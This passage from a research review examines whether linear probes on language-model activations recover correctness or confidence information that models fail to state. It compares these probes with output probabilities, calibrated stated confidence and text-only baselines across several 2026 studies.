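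The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external score. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score every time, and it accounts for much of Llama's small gap. The models could often recognise a right answer when asked about it, even though they were unlikely to write it.

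In one of the study's examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus built by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The researchers compared six answers, counting "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as right and the other four as wrong, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

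The probe's scores were less impressive than its ranking. "Volvo Buses" got 0.465, and "Volvo" got 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". If these scores were probabilities, every answer would be more likely wrong than right. K doesn't capture this because it measures only order. The ranking may not reflect knowledge of buses either, since any score that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would put the two Volvo answers first. *LUMOS* (2026) makes the related objection that studies in this field rarely check what was in the model's training data. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a model has stored a fact or a probe has found a clue that happens to point to it.

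### Right answers that the model never wrote

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written that answer. A stricter test counted a question only if no sample was right in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. The figure was then 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those where every sample was wrong.

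Some of these successes could be luck, particularly where a model produced only a few different wrong answers. But one obvious bias should make them less likely. In training, the right answers were the model's greedy choices and the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness. If the probe learned to favour answers that the model found likely, it would have given too low a score to a right answer that the model almost never writes.

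Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding got 21.2% of questions right, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score got 23.7%. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%. K averages over all pairs, so a probe can order most of them well and still put a wrong answer first. For nearly half of the questions with at least one right sample, the probe failed to select a right answer. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. This isn't possible in practice without knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy was lost because the model didn't produce the right candidate.

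### How much was already in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the most direct challenge to this research in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities, but that a badly placed cut-off obscures it.

The main experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

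The case for hidden knowledge is less clear because the model's output logits also helped distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues computed the margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, which had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was generally higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered YES every time. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins until they centred on zero.

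The probe added little in larger models of the same family. Its AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. Still, the probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

This objection is strong against any claim of hidden knowledge that rests only on a model's written answers. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cut-off does not change. Their external scores also included P(True), which, like the margin, compares the model's output scores for two verdicts. The 40% gap was therefore measured against output probabilities that were already being judged on how well they ranked answers.

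The difference in results may come from the tasks. In the logic problems, the prompt contained everything needed for the answer, while Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts that a model had to recall. Villuri and colleagues also found a larger gap between the probe and the margin on a task that their smallest model could only partly do, following an ant's moves across a grid. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. On longer paths, both were close to chance. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the margin's score beside the probe's and claiming a discovery only where the probe is clearly better. By that standard, Orgad and colleagues' results for base models count as a discovery on maths but not on trivia.

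Villuri and colleagues also criticize studies in which models write their answers freely. When they had models write out conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than a probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the text features had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The text features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which were visibly wrong. Such features should be less informative about short answers like names and numbers, but Orgad and colleagues did not compare their probes with such a baseline.

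### Bringing the answers out

If a right answer is present in the model but missing from 1,000 samples, a different prompt might produce it. Gekhman and colleagues told the models to return only the answer. They say they did not try to optimise this instruction and that a better one might have improved performance.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only what the models wrote. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the passage that preceded it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For instance, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail the reversed question, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

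GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Models answered reversed questions less accurately than direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. This resembles the gap between writing an answer and recognising it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only through activations.

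In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of reasoning more closely, partly with questions about the same four relations. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and drew up to 100 answers per question. Turning reasoning on increased the number of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, in some cases nearly doubling it. Most of the questions were simple and had no steps to work through, so the gain did not come from breaking problems into parts.

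Some of the benefit came from more computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on the four relations rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. Real reasoning helped more, and much of the additional gain came from related facts the model wrote down before answering. But reasoning that contained an invented fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

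A model may therefore be able to give an answer after writing a few hundred words even if it never gives that answer in 1,000 short replies. *Thinking to Recall* presents reasoning as a way for models to expose such knowledge, but it tested different models than *Inside-Out* did. It remains unknown whether reasoning recovers the same facts that a probe would have ranked first.

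## Probes and stated confidence compared on the same answers

Several studies from 2026 directly compare probes with stated confidence, which Gekhman and colleagues did not do. The most detailed is by Miao and Ungar, who tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on competition maths, MMLU, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions.

### A direction for accuracy and a direction for confidence

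The method depends on separating two tasks. The model receives one prompt to solve a problem, with no mention of confidence. It receives another to rate how sure it is that it could solve the problem, with an instruction not to attempt it. A joint prompt requires the rating first and then the solution.

With the first prompt, Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the last token of the prompt, using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy, grouped into bins. A second probe, trained on the confidence-only prompt, predicted the confidence the model was about to state. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy,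 and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

Like P(IK), the accuracy probe predicts success before the model answers, so it can't assess any particular answer.

Miao and Ungar then measured the cosine of the angle between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that overconfidence is a failure of readout, in which the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it writes a confidence figure.

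Miao and Ungar also computed a different kind of direction for confidence, the average activation when confidence was high minus the average when it was low, and did the same for accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem register as engagement and raise the stated confidence.

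That explanation is doubtful because the joint prompt puts the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The change might instead come from the prompt's wording or from preparation for solving the problem. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in one model, where longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence (a rank correlation of −0.41). It offers the simpler explanation that hard questions could both take more tokens and get lower ratings.

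### Steering the stated figure

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by steering along it. They asked each question under eleven framings, most with an added note, such as a warning to be very cautious or encouragement for the model to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over many questions to get the steering vector. The table shows average stated confidence on trivia with the vector subtracted, not applied, and added.

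| Model | Subtracted | Absent | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.5% | 56.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 60.6% | 67.8% |

A vector built only from maths problems also shifted confidence on the other three question sets, though weakly in Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors from base models worked on instruction-tuned versions too. Llama's average stated confidence fell from 88% to 11%.

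So the confidence direction influences the stated figure. It may partly represent compliance with the notes, which asked the model to sound cautious or bold. Miao and Ungar report no matching experiment on the accuracy direction, so the steering results do not show whether that signal affects the model's behaviour.

Their correction method combines the probe and the steering vector. For each question, the probe estimates how likely the model is to be right. The researchers then apply the steering strength that, on average, produces stated confidence at that level, and the model rates its confidence. On maths problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures work out to factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

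The stated confidence improves because the researchers insert the probe's estimate into it from outside the model. Displaying the probe's estimate beside the answer might work equally well, but the results do not include that comparison.

### What a cosine near zero shows

The claim that accuracy and stated confidence are separate signals rests largely on the cosine below 0.04. That number is less informative than it looks, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d. Qwen2.5-7B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so the typical deviation is 0.017, and about 98% of random pairs would have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. The result does show that the two probes didn't learn the same weights.

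But probes with different weights can read the same signal. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which have a correlation of 0.9 across many questions. One probe reads the first number, with weights (1, 0), and another the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is zero, yet the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9.

In general, for two linear probes with weights u and v,

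correlation of scores = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula reduces to the ordinary cosine only if all the numbers vary equally and independently, which activations do not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the variation in its data from Llama-3.3-70B was concentrated in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The other dimensions hardly affect a probe's scores, but they can dominate a comparison of probe weights.

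Ying and colleagues trained probes to detect true statements or lies in several settings and tested each probe in the other settings. The formula above, computed on the test data, explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The ordinary cosine explained 56%, and about 1% in one of their simulations.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they decode brain recordings, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives guidelines on which methods allow interpretation. A decoder may put a large weight on a channel of pure noise because subtracting that noise from another channel makes the signal there clearer. The weights describe how to extract the signal, so a channel with a large weight may not contain it.

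Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. They extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then ran four further tests. The two-number example helps to show which of these tests answer the objection:

| Test | Miao and Ungar's result | Two-number example |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 76–80°, about the same as for random sets | 90° |
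| Confidence signal left after deleting the accuracy directions | 96–99% | 100% |
| Strongest correlation between readings from the two sets | at most 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Variation in stated confidence explained by the accuracy directions | at most 5.6% | 81% |

Miao and Ungar consider the deletion test their strongest functional evidence, but the two-number example also passes it, because deleting the first number leaves the second intact. The last two tests would have revealed the shared signal, and they revealed little in Qwen2.5-7B. Those two results support the claim of separate signals much better than the angles do.

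In these tests, the accuracy directions explained only about 17–28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 55% for the original probe, so the comparison left out much of the accuracy signal.

Orthogonal directions aren't necessarily causally independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined directions that make a model refuse requests and found that deleting one could change how strongly the model represented another at right angles to it, because later layers mix them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.01 between a probe for correctness and a probe for the decision to answer or abstain, but that doesn't establish that the two directions are causally independent.

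### Forecasts of real events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests probes on questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place. Most prompts included news articles. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The researchers also tested two general models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, for which they trained only the probes.

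| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The stated probabilities were roughly accurate below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts the model gave a 75% probability were right 44% of the time.

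The probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two new sources, but it was less well calibrated than on the original test. Its ECE was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178, so the probe's ECE there was higher than that of stated confidence on the original test.

For the GLM models, too, the probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Some of this gap may come from leakage, since the reasoning sometimes contained the answer or a probability before the probe's input ended. With those cases removed, the probe's AUROC lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The GLM-4.7-Flash lead was too small to distinguish from zero on the remaining cases.

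Training may explain why the Eternis model's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did. Its developers had trained it to forecast, and the prompts included an explanation of a scoring rule that penalises misplaced confidence. Although the two signals are separate in Qwen2.5-7B, they were not independent in the Eternis model. When the researchers removed a news article or inserted a misleading one, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases.

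Probes have also outperformed stated confidence on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested two newer reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning, with a probe trained on trivia. On a different set of factual questions, one model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.436, compared with 0.826 and 0.078 for the probe. The comparison is slightly uneven because only 72% of that model's responses included a usable confidence figure. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested.

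### Medical evidence, games and photographs

Other studies test whether a model can report something besides its own chance of being right. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave short medical claims to 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and asked them to grade the supporting evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Median accuracy was 47% for the probes and 22% for the stated grades, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

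Those percentages exaggerate what the probe achieved. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. Rank correlations are better evidence of a gap. The correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probe's scores and −0.03 for the stated grades.

The labels also put the models at a disadvantage. Nearly all the graded claims came from one database of clinical trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded those by their rank within the database, labelling the top band "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". The probe could learn this convention from more than 14,000 labelled claims. The models received no examples in one version of the test and eight in the other, and did no better with eight.

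The probes' signal could also be recovered from the text of the claims alone. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim outperformed the probes, with an AUROC of 0.789 against their median of 0.718, and adding activations to it did not help for any model. Probes trained on two grading systems performed at chance on a third. Steering along the grade direction changed the models' expressed certainty no more reliably than steering along a random one. The study therefore shows that the models graded evidence badly when asked, but it provides little evidence that they graded it well internally.

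*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with hidden information, comparing probes with the models' own guesses about facts such as an opponent's card. The probes were more accurate in four of five tests. The paper also included a better control, a linear predictor trained on the raw game information. This predictor did nearly as well as the probes at estimating an opponent's strategy, but it stayed near chance at finding the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. For that task, the models' activations contained something that the predictor could not compute from the prompt.

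In the fifth test, the models' stated guesses did better than a readout from their activations. The task was to infer the secret word in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the word that the others are giving clues about. Sobotka and colleagues could not use their usual probe for this, so they compared activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words, without any training on labelled games.

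*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses "internal confidence" to mean the average token probability of the answer, not a probe's score. When Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images, identified food in about 100 clean photographs, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence had one of 0.49. But the model got 99% of them right, so both figures depend on roughly one mistake. In very dark photographs, where accuracy fell to 22%, token probability scored 0.62 and stated confidence 0.68. The study measured output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the activations contain further information.

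Probes can also be poor at detecting whether an answer is correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations predicted stated confidence fairly well but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

### A trained probe against an untrained report

A probe learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect, so a fairer test would use the same labeled answers to recalibrate the model's stated confidence. This would remove much of the difference in calibration between the two.

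Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 80% in another 100, of which 50 are right. Its ECE is 32.5 percentage points. A program can use these graded answers to replace every "95%" with 60% and every "80%" with 50%. If new answers are right at the same rates, the ECE falls to about zero. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because the program doesn't change the order of the confidence values. It still can't separate the 40 wrong answers stated at 95% from the 60 right ones.

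*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* makes the same point about rescaling and shows the effect in a maths experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a method intended to improve its stated confidence, then tested it on problems from American maths competitions. After recalibration, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. But the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative. The forecasting comparison used stated figures without recalibration, so the Eternis model's gap of 0.093 against 0.044 may be only weak evidence of hidden information.

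Rescaling can fail when conditions change. Ferdous fitted a correction on clean photographs, where it cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

A gap in AUROC is stronger evidence because rescaling can't close it, but the probe's training on labels may still account for some of it. Training a text-only classifier on the same labels is one way to measure this advantage. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) did so for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The text classifier scored 0.778 and 0.773, and the probe scored 0.814 and 0.809. A text classifier trained on the same examples could therefore match most of the probe's performance without using the model's hidden states.

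Some of the gap may also reflect question difficulty. Once Kirin included question difficulty in the baseline, activations from early in the reasoning added little when all questions were compared together. They still helped distinguish two answers to the same question.

Methods that don't use labels avoid the problem, but their results are weaker. Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method only narrowly beat the models' own answers, and the untrained readout in The Chameleon did worse than the models' guesses.

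A developer who has answers already marked right or wrong can train a probe on them and use it as a warning system. But the need for these labels matters a great deal to the claim that a model knows more than it reports. The probe learned from them which activations indicate that an answer is probably wrong, and the model may have no process that does the same.

### Larger and newer models

Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and leave open whether their results hold at larger scales. Other studies used larger models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) used directions for stated confidence to steer reasoning models, including Olmo 3 32B. The medical and strategic-play studies included models with 70 billion parameters. GLM-4.5-Air is larger still, with 106 billion parameters, although it uses only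 about 12 billion for each token. The results on GLM-4.5-Air are the best evidence that a probe can outperform stated confidence in a large model, but they cover only forecasting questions.

These studies show no consistent trend with model size. The probe's lead on forecasts was at least as large in GLM-4.5-Air as in the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash once the researchers removed leakage. In the medical study, probes worked best on the smallest model, with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.704 on the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe's lead over the output logits nearly disappeared as model size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

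The strongest commercial models have not been tested in these comparisons. Sobotka and colleagues note that the developers of closed models such as GPT-5 do not give outside researchers access to activations. ConfidenceBench found that some of these models state their confidence much more accurately than small open models do, so a probe may have less room to improve on it. The developers could run the comparison themselves, since it needs only recorded activations and a set of answers marked as correct or incorrect.

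## What the probes may be reading instead

Many properties of a question correlate with whether a model answers it correctly. Models make more mistakes on questions about obscure people than about well-known ones, on open questions than on yes–no ones, and in some subjects than in others. A probe that detected any of these properties would have an AUROC well above 0.5, even if nothing in the activations marked the answer itself as wrong.

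The 30% score for "Sydney" may reflect only that people and models often get Australia's capital wrong. If so, anyone who knew that could have given the same warning, and the model would have had no inside information that it failed to pass on.

### Statements with "not" in them

A probe that detects truth should reverse its classification when someone adds "not" to a statement. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods this way in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). One was Burns and colleagues' unsupervised search, and the other was a small neural network of the kind Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements labelled true or false. Neither method generalised reliably from plain statements to negated ones.

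A probe might learn whether two names belong together instead of whether a statement is true. It would then correctly score "Riga is in Latvia" above "Riga is in Estonia", but it would also wrongly score "Riga is not in Latvia" above "Riga is not in Estonia".

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used plain and negated statements together, covering the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false.

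Probes that separated only true from false did moderately well on the subject they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other two. In some settings they did worse than asking the model. They also often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure for rejecting unclear cases. The probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed learned three categories (true, false and neither) and used every token in the statement instead of only the last. It transferred to new subjects better than any of the others.

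When a probe fails on negated statements, the activations may still contain the relevant information, and a better probe may recover more of it. The improvement is limited evidence of this, though, because each test sentence stated one simple fact and the probe may have recognised the invented names only because they were unfamiliar.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that a probe trained on human labels learns what people know, which may differ from what the model has stored. Researchers can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, but the model may never have encountered Bissau. If the probe then gives a statement a score of 0.5, the model may be uncertain, or the probe may be unable to classify the statement.

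When models write their own answers, the main difficulty is getting probes to transfer between tasks. Orgad and colleagues' probes rarely beat a simple probability measure outside the skill they were trained on. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which design choices help. It compares 19 ways of summarising a model's activations, attention and output probabilities across five models and seven question sets, varying one choice at a time.

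When the training and test questions came from the same set, linear probes on raw activations or attention were hard to beat, and they needed only 128 to 256 answers marked right or wrong to work fairly well. Accuracy fell on new question sets, especially when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice, and raw activations lost much of their advantage. Compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, held up better, and more complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Raw activations contain a lot of detail about a question's subject and format, and a probe with thousands of weights can use any detail that happens to correlate with correctness in its training set.

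Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on the seven question sets to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes could still partly separate true claims from false ones, but several scored close to chance on some subjects. For the Gemma and Llama models, methods that need no training often did as well as the probes or better.

### Whether the model is recalling something

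Even a probe that works well within one subject may be detecting how the model produced its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that a model can recall something false.

Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. (Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.) The model may use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the answer is Honolulu. A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston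 may also complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", but only as a guess.

To separate these two kinds of error, the team asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the computation and measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. A large change means that the answer depended on what the model associates with that name. They called a wrong answer an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

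The team then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

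Every signal detected unassociated errors well, including a count of Wikipedia page views, which uses nothing from the model. None detected associated errors reliably. Mistral gave similar results, and its best probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training had not taught it to tell these two kinds apart. When the team instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

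Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but their share rose with the person's fame, from about 1% for the least popular people to about 29% for the most popular. A user who asks mainly about well-known subjects will therefore see more of the errors that probes tend to miss. "Sydney" is probably one of these errors, since texts often mention Sydney and Australia together.

Some of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers on one internal measure, so it is not surprising that other internal measures also separate the two poorly. They acknowledge part of this problem, but reply that associated errors also resembled correct answers in two tests not used in the sorting, in which they corrupted the activations at the person's name or at the last token.

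The scores in the table are also consistent with the probes detecting some information about truth. On associated errors, the best probe scored 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while token probability and popularity were no better than guessing, so the probe must have detected something beyond those two measures. Its score is close to what Orgad and colleagues' probes achieved on questions where a model kept repeating one mistake.

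Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, investigated which part of the text a probe's information comes from. They trained probes on 12 models and four sets of factual questions. Then they blocked the flow of information from a question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", to the answer, and checked whether the probe's output changed. They called a case question-anchored if the output changed, because it depended on the link between question and answer, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

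Two further tests supported the distinction. The team took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with one from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's predictions changed much more often in question-anchored cases. The team also ran the model on its answer alone, which left the predictions in answer-anchored cases almost unchanged.

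The models were more accurate on question-anchored cases, which were about well-known subjects more often than answer-anchored cases were. This fits Cheang and colleagues' account, in which information flows strongly from the subject to the answer only when the model has learned something about the subject.

The answer-anchored cases raise a separate doubt. If a probe's output is the same without the question, the probe must be detecting something in the answer itself, such as vague wording or an implausible name. A reader might notice the same thing without access to the activations.

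The distinction is still useful in practice. On Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine, an ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 0.702. Using separate probes for the two kinds of case raised this to 0.746, and adjusting the attention between question and answer raised it to 0.791.

### Difficulty that an outsider could detect

A classifier can predict surprisingly well from the question alone whether a language model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave only the questions to sBERT, a small model that turns sentences into vectors but has stored few facts. It has 22.7 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for LLaMA-3-8B. They then trained a classifier on the vectors to predict whether LLaMA would answer correctly. Across six question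 sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

Seo and colleagues identify several reasons why the type of question can predict whether a model's answer is marked correct. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the topic alone predicts success. Two-option questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Answer keys can also be faulty. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark other correct answers wrong, and a classifier can learn which types of question have this problem.

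The team then reduced these shortcuts by removing two-option questions, testing on topics absent from training, or both. The table compares sBERT's AUROC with that of a probe on LLaMA's own activations, here a three-layer neural network. Explain is a set of questions that need long answers.

| Question set | sBERT, original | Probe, original | sBERT, shortcuts reduced | Probe, shortcuts reduced |
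|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe scored 0.89 on ParaRel, but sBERT scored 0.83 without any information about LLaMA. With the shortcuts reduced, both scores fell on all four sets. sBERT's fell further on three of them, so the probe's lead widened there, from 6 to 13 percentage points on ParaRel. On Explain, the probe's lead shrank from 15 to 7 points.

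Seo and colleagues attribute the probe's lead over sBERT to the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which probably overstates that awareness. The subtraction assumes that the two contributions to AUROC are additive, which they need not be. sBERT also encodes so little knowledge that its output may not reflect whether a question concerns an obscure person, while a larger outside model's could. Any information about the question that sBERT misses is then wrongly counted as the model's self-awareness.

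The probe was also not always the best way to get at the remaining information. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and used its highest probabilities for the first token of the answer as a score. With the shortcuts reduced, this score beat the probe on ParaRel, HotpotQA and Mintaka, although by only 0.01 on HotpotQA.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used much more capable models as outside predictors. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors were given the models' answers, Qwen was better at judging both sets, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers. When they were given only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. Llama predicted Llama's results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted them with 78.2%.

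Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would score about as well. Two predictors that had learned almost nothing would also get equal scores.

Xiao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. Its input was the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. They compared it with other versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on the answers of a single model. The table shows the AUROC on MMLU.

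| Model whose answers were judged | Predictor trained on that model | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
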